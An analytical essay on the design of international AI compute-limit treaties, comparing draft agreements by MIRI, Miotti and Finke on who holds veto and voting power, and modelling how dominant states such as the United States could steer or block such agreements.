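# The design of multilateral AI agreements and whether it limits the power of dominant states

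## What an AI agreement contains and how a state can steer it

In an international AI agreement, states promise one another to restrict, or at least examine, the AI systems that companies and governments build on their territory. Most proposals either cap the computing power that developers may use to train a model or require tests of a finished model before its release. States have signed voluntary declarations and opened talks, and researchers have published draft treaties, but as of December 2026 no agreement limiting training compute is in force.

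The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable AI systems, and the United States has several times as much computing power as China. An agreement could include many other states, but it is disputed whether including them would constrain the strongest state or leave it free to steer the agreement. A state steers an agreement when it moves the text or operation towards its own preferences and away from what the other parties would have chosen. A party is a state that the agreement binds. A state that has signed but not ratified is a signatory, and the agreement may not bind it yet.

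### What the rules would cover

Training a large model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, using a vast amount of data. Engineers measure the computation this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A compute limit caps either the FLOP used in training or the number of chips that anyone may hold outside monitored sites.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting development of AI far smarter than humans. The draft would ban every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for smaller ones. The ban would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1,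 a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would also have ruled out GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development.

Treaty scholars define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. An agreement that caps computation at 10²⁴ operations is very deep. One that caps it at 10³⁰ would probably have no depth this decade, because the largest machine that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects for 2030 would need about a year and a half at full speed to reach the cap.

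Because outsiders cannot see a FLOP count, Scher and colleagues would also prohibit holding more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.) An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so sixteen running at their theoretical peak would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban threshold. A developer with 16 unmonitored H100s could avoid the approval procedure for a small run but could hardly complete a forbidden one. Verification, or checking that other parties comply, therefore starts with finding the chips. The draft relies on supply-chain tracking, power-consumption data, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to do this.

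An agreement on testing covers the model itself. Evaluators get access before release and test whether the model can, for instance, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control. The agreement has to specify who tests, what counts as failure, and whether anyone can then stop the release. American practice doesn't include the power to stop a release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, also has evaluation agreements with five companies. A treaty that copied these arrangements would require very little of the United States.

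### Blocking rights

A blocking right is any rule that lets one party, or a small group, stop a decision. The simplest is a veto, which a named party can use alone, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state formally objects. The UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons use this rule. In November 2026 they produced only a promise to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, although most countries supported work towards a treaty, according to campaigners cited in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). A high voting threshold can have the same effect as a veto. The most important decisions of the International Monetary Fund need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them with its share of a little over 16 percent. An entry-into-force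 condition sets which states, or how many, must ratify a treaty before it binds anyone. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

The value of a blocking right depends on what happens when a decision fails. Before an agreement exists, failure means no limit, which suits a state that wants to keep building. Afterwards, failure usually leaves the existing limit in place. A fixed FLOP limit weakens over time because, as Scher and colleagues point out, better algorithms and data make models trained at a given scale more capable every year. A party that could block amendments could therefore loosen a compute limit in practice by refusing to lower it, though a cautious party could use the same right to stop anyone from raising it.

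### Who is dominant

A state is dominant if the agreement needs its participation and it would lose less than the others without an agreement. Computing power mainly affects how much the agreement needs a state's participation. The UN's scientific panel on AI, in the 2026 report that Tanner and colleagues summarise, put the American share of computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* gave the same split in April 2025, so the panel's figures may rest on older data than their date suggests. In a newer estimate based on customs and production records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calculates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there.

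The Chinese figures are less certain than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese supercomputer data as a lower bound because so little is public about the country's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illicitly by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even if the Chinese share were doubled, the American share would still be more than twice as large. Chinese factories will not close the gap soon either, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

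The lead in models is harder to measure, and it is clearer on benchmarks than in everyday use, where it is slight. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In April 2026 CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind, though CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two competitors. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gives a gap of under three percent in March 2026. That figure comes from the Arena leaderboard, where users choose between two models' answers and where the best American model had 1,503 points against 1,464 for the best Chinese one. The percentage means little, since such scores have no natural zero. On the chess-style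 rating scale that leaderboards of this kind use, a 39-point lead means that users prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

Whether the United States also loses less without an agreement depends on its outside option, meaning what a state can expect if it refuses an agreement or leaves it. A government that sees AI as a race it is winning will think its outside option is good, and this seems to be the US government's view. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026 on the ground that America must stay ahead of China. Scher and colleagues would reply that if the race ends in human extinction, the leader's outside option is as bad as everyone else's. Dominance therefore depends partly on how dangerous a government believes AI to be, and a frightening enough accident could weaken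 it even if the distribution of chips stayed the same.

China's participation is just as necessary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The label "dominant state" therefore fits the United States best, but no serious compute limit would work without China.

Several other governments have leverage over the supply of AI chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japan supplies over half of the silicon wafers and about 70 percent of the light-sensitive coatings, and two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make roughly four fifths of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Japanese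 and Korean shares come from an unsigned web page, *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, and are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Memory is Huawei's main constraint, which shows how powerful such a hold can be. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 to 1 in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But this leverage is against China and in line with American export controls. It is less clear whether the same suppliers would ever use it against the United States. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led group on chip and mineral supply, in June 2026, and Taiwan has endorsed its principles.

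### Five points at which a state can steer

A state can start steering an agreement before drafting begins, through the choice of forum and members. In 2026 a government could take AI issues to the UN's Global Dialogue, with all 193 member states, to Pax Silica, with 24 signatories, or to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed. The United States and China also agreed to hold their own dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. A strong state can negotiate seriously in the forum whose members it prefers and send junior officials to the others. The United States took part in the UN meeting at the working level, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) acknowledges that the process proposed there cannot bind the United States or China.

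The next stage is drafting the text, where the choice of a compute limit can determine which states are most restricted. Among the 2025 models for which Epoch AI has compute estimates, most of the Chinese ones lie between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. A ceiling on training compute at 10²⁵ FLOP would have blocked the largest American runs but allowed most of those Chinese models, while a ceiling at 10²⁷ would have restricted neither side. If the text also let developers keep their existing models, it would favour whoever had trained the biggest. Drafters can also add an opt-out, a clause that lets a party avoid or replace an obligation while remaining in the agreement.

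The entry-into-force condition gives a state a third way to steer the agreement. If the treaty names the United States among the states that must ratify, the United States can delay it for everyone else and ask for changes in return for its signature. If the United States is not on the list, the treaty can take effect without it, but then roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power may lie outside the limit.

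Once the treaty is in force, a state can steer it by running the organisation that administers it. Someone has to appoint and pay the inspectors, supply intelligence on where to look, and decide whether an odd pattern of electricity use is a breach. Scher and colleagues would put a council in charge, with the United States and China as its initial members, and would allow changes to the FLOP thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Under such a design, much of the agreement's content would be decided after ratification.

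Last, a state can threaten to leave. This threat can also work at each earlier stage, often without anyone voicing it, because the other negotiators know how many chips each state has. But an American exit from a compute limit would also free China from it, so the threat is convincing only if Washington would prefer an open race to the agreement on offer.

### Telling steering apart from agreement

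Suppose a treaty caps compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit the strongest state asked for. If the other parties wanted 10²⁴ and gave way, that state raised the limit by a factor of a hundred. It had no effect on the limit if they wanted 10²⁶ all along, but the treaty's text would be the same. Measuring a state's influence therefore requires knowing what the other parties would have chosen without it, which no one observes directly.

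The drafting record can also mislead. Drafters who expect a strong state to refuse may write its preferred number into the first version, leaving no sign of pressure in the record. Governments also exaggerate their opening demands so they have something to concede. Sometimes there is no text to examine. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks.

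One of three useful tests is to compare successive drafts and see which clauses weaken, and after whose objections. Before the November meeting in Geneva, Brazil and six other countries proposed to launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, but the final decision instead extended discussions for two years. The decision was far from the proposal, but that difference alone does not show who caused it.

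Another test is to compare the text with each state's stated position. If the text is close to one state's position and far from most others, that state may have steered it, but a text close to every state's position gives no evidence of who did. The Geneva outcome is closest to the position of Russia and the United States, which both want more freedom to develop such weapons. But the advocacy groups cited by the Los Angeles Times blamed the obstruction largely on Russia, so the United States may have got an outcome close to its position in large part because Russia objected.

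The most informative test of whether a strong state steers an agreement is to see what changes when that state joins or leaves. The Paris call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration of November 2026, commits companies to permit some independent testing of their models. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it remains open to new endorsements. If the United States joined later and the testing commitment shrank at the same time, that would be better evidence of steering than any resemblance between a text and an American speech. But states choose when to join or leave. A government may join because the text had already changed to suit it, or leave because an election changed its policy, so the clearest evidence comes from cases in which it joined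 or left for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

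## Who decides in the draft agreements on compute limits

No state has ever joined or left a compute limit, so nobody can yet observe what changes when the strongest state does. The next best evidence is the draft agreements, which specify who would make each decision if states adopted them as written. They cover who may join, what the limit applies to, who checks compliance, who can block a change and what consequences a state would face for leaving. Three of these drafts ban training above the same figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, but give very different groups of states control over that figure.

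### A council of two

The most detailed text is the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs known when the draft appeared used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five hundred times the cap. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the draft would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities, would need about a thousand years at full speed to repeat such a run. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025.

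Existing models would stay in use. Developers have published the weights of many large models, and no treaty can recall them, so the draft only caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. A country that enters the agreement with the best models therefore keeps them. Scher and colleagues still list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan, because the United States could no longer extend it.

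The Executive Council that would govern the agreement starts with the United States and China, and according to MIRI they may "perhaps ultimately" be its only members. The council decides by consensus, and it sets policy and the budget. It also appoints and can recall the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that tracks chips and reviews training runs. Any one council member can veto the agency's decisions. Only council members contribute to the regular budget, so the agency would depend on the two powers for its money as well as its leadership.

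Any other state that joins takes on the full obligations but gets no vote. It can request an inspection, recommend amendments, send a representative to the division that defines forbidden research, and attend a review conference every three years. The council may invite selected parties to its debates.

The United States and China could also block training runs in other countries' data centres. An Indian laboratory training a model with 10²³ FLOP, which falls in the supervised range, would have to give the agency its training code and supervised access to its data. It would then need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The agency must also approve every transfer of AI chips, and each council member can veto the agency, so either country could stop a shipment from South Korea to India. The agency must pass everything it learns, unfiltered,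 to both governments.

The United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, it could ask for a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access within 24 hours. But the council has to approve such inspections by consensus, and the draft doesn't require the suspected state to abstain. The consensus rule probably also covers a formal finding that a party has broken the agreement. If an inspection were blocked, the other side would still have its own intelligence service, on which the draft relies heavily.

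The agency proposes changes to the ceiling, and either council member can veto them. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the ceiling immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. It is not quite clear whether a council member can block the change before then. Under the article, the change seems to stand for the full thirty days, but according to the commentary on it, any council member can veto the agency's rapid decisions. This is a serious ambiguity in an emergency measure, because a state that disliked a lower ceiling would object on the first day.

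The limit of 10²⁴ operations therefore stays in place until the United States and China both want to change it. Scher and colleagues present this protection against sudden loosening as a strength, but better algorithms would still weaken the limit gradually. The researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, more than GPT-4 used. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research into more efficient training.

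Scher and colleagues defend having so few decision-makers mostly on grounds of speed. AI changes quickly, and the agreement can respond faster and more flexibly if fewer parties must approve changes. They also argue that decision-making power should reflect that no AI agreement can work without these two countries. The amendment clause follows the same reasoning. An amendment binds every party once the council agrees on it, and the council need not adopt other parties' recommendations. A government that joined under a ceiling of 10²⁴ could later be bound by one of 10²³ or 10²⁶ without its consent. Admitting a third council member would presumably also require the consent of the first two, and each would be giving the new member a veto over its own plans.

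The draft makes leaving difficult, at least on paper. A party must give twelve months' notice and cite extraordinary events that threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or move them out of its territory to places the council approves. Afterwards it remains a lawful target for what the draft calls protective actions, which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI facilities. Taken literally, the withdrawal terms would require the Netherlands to give up the advanced chip-making machines on its soil if it left. The same terms apply to the United States, but it's hard to see who would enforce them against a nuclear power that refused.

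Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms that they left out of their draft agreement. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing a licence. The parties could place key data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a party withdrew. Any of these would restrain a dominant state more than the withdrawal clause does, because none requires anyone to be willing to attack that state.

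### Drafts that spread control more widely

The November text revises an earlier one that distributed power quite differently. The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same FLOP thresholds and sixteen-chip limit, but it sets up an international agency modelled on existing arms control bodies. The agency has a conference in which every party has one vote, and a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council get permanent seats on the council, and the conference elects the other ten members with regard to geographic balance.

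Those permanent seats carry no veto. Most decisions, including approval of a challenge inspection or a new compute ceiling, need a simple majority, while appointing or recalling the Director-General takes two thirds. When all fifteen members are present, eight can change the ceiling over American and Chinese objections. The five permanent members couldn't block a decision by boycotting the meeting on their own, because the quorum is two thirds of the council and the ten elected members would still meet it. To break the quorum, the United States would need five other members to stay away too.

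The agency also does the daily work. It reviews supervised training runs itself, and a run may go ahead if the agency hasn't responded within 30 days. It keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a violation, which it reports to all parties. It has a right to advance notice of chip transfers between parties and to observe them, and it starts from a presumption of approval. All parties contribute to the budget on a scale derived from UN dues. In almost every clause where the later text names the United States and China, this text relies on an official or a vote instead.

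An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), leaves most institutional details for later. It would ban systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and make states regulate those above 10²¹. Any state could join, and the treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. No state could block its entry into force by refusing to ratify, which removes one of the usual ways to influence a treaty. But two states such as Iceland and Malta could bring it into force without affecting any large training run.

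Miotti's draft treaty requires the parties to meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute ceiling, but it doesn't give them a voting rule. Under general treaty law, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so without a voting rule each party could probably refuse a lower ceiling for itself. An international agency would later take over setting the thresholds, and could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build advanced AI safely. The treaty only commits states to negotiate in good faith about creating this agency, so a dominant state could join the treaty first and bargain later over the agency that would control the ceiling.

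This text is in one respect the harshest of the three towards the leading country, because it prohibits possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them. GPT-4 and every larger model would become illegal, and the United States has the most to lose from that. A state can withdraw by giving six months' notice and stating the extraordinary events that led to its decision, and it would keep its chips when it leaves.

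| | Miotti | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Supervision above | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 10²² FLOP |
| Existing models above the ceiling | Illegal to possess or use | Legal, with further training capped at 10²³ FLOP | Legal, with further training capped at 10²³ FLOP |
| Who clears a supervised run | National regulators | The agency, with silence counting as approval after 30 days | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
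| Who changes the ceiling | Yearly conference with no voting rule, later an agency | Majority of a fifteen-member council | The agency, subject to a veto by the United States or China |
| Who orders a surprise inspection | Left to later negotiation | Majority of the council | The United States and China together |

Two other proposals don't rely on a fixed ceiling. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, developers could train above a compute threshold if they passed audits. Whoever appoints the auditors and decides what counts as a pass would then have control. Forethought, a research organisation, has outlined an international project to build AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) in which members would vote in proportion to their equity. A state that owned more than half of the project could win any simple-majority vote alone, however many small shareholders joined.

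### Two seats or fifteen

The main argument for the two-power council is that the United States and China each have a veto in practice, even if the agreement doesn't grant one, because either can wreck a compute limit by ignoring it. If a fifteen-member council outvoted the United States to lower the ceiling, the treaty would quite possibly not include the country that owns most of the chips. A great power that expects to lose such votes will not join. A formal veto removes that reason to stay out, and limiting the veto to two countries means fewer countries can hold up an urgent tightening of the limit.

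The two powers should also be good at inspecting each other because they are rivals. Each has a large intelligence service and good reason to suspect the other of cheating. Neither will trust an agency's assurance in place of its own analysis, and the two-power design doesn't require it to. Sharing sensitive findings between two governments is also less risky than sharing them among fifteen.

The case for broad control is strongest when a great power cheats. If credible evidence emerged of an illegal training run in China, China could block a two-member council from acting, and the United States would have to tolerate the run or act alone. On a fifteen-member council, eight votes could send inspectors, and a Chinese refusal to admit them would be a public breach of the treaty. China would still have to approve the individual inspectors, as the inspected party does in both drafts. Other governments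 also have interests that neither superpower represents. A compute ceiling limits what their companies may train, and their citizens would die in the same catastrophe if the ceiling's supporters are right about the danger.

Most voters in the fifteen-seat version would have few chips. A majority could set a very low ceiling while giving up little itself, or sell its votes to whichever great power offered more. Ten elected members might not defend the limit any better than two frightened superpowers. Which design restrains the great powers more depends largely on whether one expects them to disagree.

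If Washington and Beijing agree, the other parties have no effective way to stop the two-power council. Suppose that after four years the two powers decide that a joint project to build superintelligence has become safe enough, and other governments think they are wrong. The two powers could remove the ceiling by amendment on their own. They might not need to, because the agency can authorise specific runs above the ceiling for activities that the Director-General considers safe, and the two powers choose the Director-General. The other parties could send recommendations, complain to the council about its own conduct, or attend the next review conference. If they left in protest, they would have to give up their own chips. The draft does permit any party to take protective action against anyone who is building superintelligence, including council members. But a country such as Belgium could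 not strike American or Chinese data centres, and the council would review whether any protective action was justified.

Scher and colleagues respond to a related worry, that their plan would enable authoritarianism. They accept that governments could misuse centralised chips, monitored training and lists of tracked researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and one to ten people might control it. They argue that the agreement would allow time to set up better institutions, and that safeguards such as multilateral controls, narrowly drawn powers and transparency could reduce abuse in the meantime. They say that the two countries will have an outsized say on the council in any case. They leave further seats to negotiation, and expect that states with significant power or leverage over AI development may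 obtain them.

This is a decent reason to prefer the agreement to an unregulated race. It doesn't show that the agreement needs a council that nobody else can check, and the fifteen-seat draft is evidence that the same institute once thought otherwise. A smaller change would meet much of the objection. The two powers could still lower the ceiling by themselves, as quickly as before, but would need the consent of, say, half the other parties to raise it. However, Washington and Beijing would be giving up their right to end the halt together, and either might refuse to join on those terms.

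### Whether everyone has to join

Some critics doubt that any of these councils would matter, since a country outside the agreement could go on building, and they expect that reckless states would take the lead once cautious ones stopped. MIRI concedes part of this in a post defending its draft, acknowledging that a pause can't eliminate the risk without worldwide coverage. Outsiders could hire researchers from member states, host secret laboratories for them, undercut their companies and keep improving algorithms. Outsiders also make monitoring more expensive, which discourages small states from joining early.

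MIRI replies that outsiders would lack chips, because the supply chain runs through a handful of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art hardware, and the chips already outside would wear out and become obsolete. Members would monitor their own data centres for outsiders renting computing time remotely, and a "do-not-assist" rule would bar their citizens from funding, teaching or working on banned research anywhere.

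The coalition would also try to grow. Members would get access to its computing clusters for approved uses, and richer parties would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would face a ban on chip purchases, import bans on their AI services, economic sanctions and, if they seemed close to superintelligence, sabotage.

This argument is persuasive when applied to holdouts with few chips, but how long it would hold is less certain. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate of threefold a year, they would cancel a hundredfold disadvantage in computing power in a little over four years. An isolated programme could hardly match a rate that the whole industry achieved together, and MIRI expects a state with little computing power to need many years to close the gap. MIRI's historical examples are weaker. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear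 programme as models for handling holdouts, but North Korea still built nuclear weapons. If MIRI is right that a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, enforcement could not be allowed to fail even once.

A coalition can do without most of the world's governments because they have few chips, but it can't do without the United States. If the United States refused to join, most of the world's AI computing power would lie outside the agreement, and export controls would work against the coalition instead of for it. Partial adoption therefore removes small states' leverage but leaves the dominant state's intact.

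A country such as Kenya that refused to join would lose access to the chip market and face the threat of sanctions. Nearly every state might therefore sign, so a long list of parties would be little evidence that they approved of the ceiling or of the two governments that control it. The sequence MIRI proposes adds to this effect, because other countries would join an agreement that the United States and China had already finished. Those two would start with joint declarations, go on to notify each other of major training runs, and then negotiate limits and test verification together.

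The countries that make chips and chip machinery are in a better position. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players because the coalition's hold over outsiders depends on their factories. Neither has a seat on the initial council. Taiwan might not even be a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and accept inspections, as it does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would then follow rules it had no formal part in making. The Dutch government, at least, could demand a vote in return for its cooperation, though its dependence on American protection might deter it.

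### Who decides when the limits end

Few who propose a halt want it to last forever, so somebody must eventually decide that training may grow again. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving AI safety problems, but leave the details open. Finke (2026) addresses this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. He assumes that the NATO members and China agree to a compute limit, that some weaker AI developers stay outside it, and that no party has the technical means to switch off another's chips. Parties would then comply mainly to protect their reputations.

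Finke looked at earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that sets a criterion for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He then compared possible criteria for an AI agreement. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing to race. A panel of experts might judge the risk better, though governments that weigh the dangers differently may not want to be bound by its verdict. Another criterion would keep the limits in place until states create a joint global AI project. If it named a particular state as a necessary member, that state could keep the limits in force by declining to take part.

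Finke recommends an agreement that would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The organisation would only propose them, and the parties would have to agree. If they couldn't, they could agree to extend the agreement for two years or else terminate it. Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone, because some parties will fear AI more than others, so some would find its conditions too lax and others too strict.

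Compared with MIRI's draft, Finke's plan reverses who benefits from deadlock. MIRI's agreement has unlimited duration, so if the United States and China disagree about relaxing the ceiling, the ceiling stays and the more cautious of the two gets its way. Finke's plan would apparently let the agreement lapse if the parties agreed on neither conditions nor an extension, so a state that wanted to resume the race would only have to keep refusing. Fearing this, the others might accept weak conditions in year five rather than have none, and the state that would fare best without an agreement would gain the most.

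Alternatively, Finke suggests that if unanimity looks out of reach, a chosen subset of the signatories could move the agreement to its next phase. That would stop a minor party from holding up everyone else. But the choice of subset would then determine who controls that move, and if the subset consisted of the United States and China, the result would look much like MIRI's council.

Finke also wants to let parties withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members who gave notice when the work began would be free to respond by the time it finished. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28 percent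 had notice periods of four months or less. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

The strongest member could use the same withdrawal clause, and the notice period looks less adequate in that case. The United States wouldn't need to build anything before leaving, because it would already have its data centres and Finke's plan doesn't require it to disable them. The other parties would have four months to prepare, but the fastest schedule he cites for building a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months. MIRI's plan would protect them more, because it requires a year's notice and the chips must be disabled or removed before the year ends, provided that the United States complied with those terms as it left.

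## Formal models of vetoes, votes and the number of parties

The draft agreements differ mainly in who can block a decision, and political scientists have studied blocking with simple mathematics for decades. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He was writing about presidents, parliamentary chambers and coalition parties, but a state whose consent a treaty needs also fits the definition. He argued that change becomes less likely as the number of veto players increases, their positions move further apart and each becomes more united internally.

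### A cap that every state can veto

Suppose three states negotiate a cap on training compute. Caps are given as exponents of ten, so 27 means 10²⁷ FLOP and each step down is a tenfold cut. Without an agreement, the states expect training runs to reach 28. Each state has a favourite cap and likes other caps less the further they are from it, in either direction.

State A wants a cap of 27. Having no agreement is one step from that ideal, so A will accept any cap within one step of 27, from 26 to 28, assuming that an indifferent state says yes. B wants 26 and accepts 24 to 28, while C wants 25 and accepts 22 to 28. If each state has a veto, the cap must lie in all three ranges, which leaves 26 to 28. Tsebelis calls the set of options that can replace the status quo its winset. Here A alone determines the lower end of the winset, because it minds the lack of an agreement least.

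If a state D that wants 27.5 also gets a veto, it accepts only 27 to 28, so the winset shrinks to that range and the strictest possible cap becomes ten times looser. A newcomer that wanted 24 would accept anything from 20 to 28, so the winset would stay the same. In this model, another veto never makes a stricter cap possible, and it rules out some strict caps whenever the newcomer wants a looser limit than A does. The new veto player could also be domestic. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and if the senator whose vote completes that majority wanted 27.5, the range would shrink in the same way.

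The result assumes that states care only about the cap and that a newcomer adds only its vote. But countries that make chips or chip-making machines can also threaten to cut A off unless it signs. Suppose this threat makes having no deal as bad for A as a cap two steps from its ideal. A would then accept any cap down to 25, and the first three states could agree on 25. This would tighten the possible limit a further tenfold, even if the suppliers never voted.

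### The advantage of proposing first

A winset shows which caps could pass, and it usually contains several. *Veto players in presidential regimes* notes that such models predict how likely a policy is to change, not which policy will replace it. The textbook chapter *Veto Players* explains that predicting the replacement requires knowing who sets the agenda and who can only react. A state that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose the cap in the winset closest to its own ideal.

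| Who makes the offer | A, B and C | A, B and C, with suppliers threatening A | A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| B | 26 | 26 | 27 |
| C | 26 | 25 | 27 |
| D | not present | not present | 27.5 |

If A makes the offer, the suppliers' threat doesn't lower the cap. A would now accept a cap of 25, but it can still offer 27 because B and C prefer that to no limit. Pressure on a dominant state therefore lowers the cap only if someone else makes the offer.

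D's arrival helps A even when A has no control over the draft. B and C can no longer propose 26, and the best they can get D to accept is 27, which is what A wanted. A dominant state that prefers a loose cap could therefore invite a government that wants an even looser one and let that government object. The United States may have benefited from Russian objections in Geneva in a similar way.

The advantage of proposing first depends on the offer being final. If B could make a counteroffer, the result would probably lie somewhere in between and would favour whichever state would be harmed less by delay. In a dispute over compute, that is likely to be the state with the most chips.

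### When a strong state wants an exemption

Using a single scale also means assuming that the same cap applies to everyone, whereas treaty negotiators have to settle whom the cap binds. William Riker had argued that a second parliamentary chamber doesn't alter the outcome when legislators disagree along only one dimension. Tsebelis objected, similarly, that legislatures rarely decide on one dimension.

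Suppose A most wants a cap of 25 for everyone else and 28 for itself, which is effectively no limit. B still wants 26 for all, and C wants 25 for all. A deal now consists of two numbers, one for A and one for the rest, so it can be drawn as a point on a graph. The table gives the straight-line distance from each state's preferred deal to three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Distance for A | Distance for B | Distance for C |
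|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| A exempt, the others capped at 25 | 0 | 2.2 | 3 |
| Everyone capped at 25 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 |

All three states prefer either deal, with or without an exemption for A, to no deal. If A makes the offer, it gets its exemption, and B and C's vetoes don't help them because they would rather be restrained without A than have no state restrained. If C makes the offer, A gets no exemption. A refused a cap of 25 in the earlier example, but here it values the others' restraint so highly that it would just accept the same limit in return.

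This result would change if B and C cared about falling behind A. If either government feared an unrestricted A more than a race with no limits on anyone, it would veto the exemption, and A would have to offer something else. A veto therefore protects weaker states from an unequal treaty only if they would prefer no treaty to that one.

### A cap that loosens while nobody changes it

Suppose again that there is a single scale, and that A, B and C agreed on a cap of 26 before D arrived. A would like to raise the cap and C would like to lower it, but each can block the other's change.

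Better algorithms then make a run at 26 as capable as a run at 27 used to be. If the states care about what models can do rather than the number of operations, each now wants a cap one step lower. A's ideal becomes 26, the cap already in force, so A vetoes any cut. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, this change would take a little over two years. A would then have the limit on capability it originally wanted without amending the text.

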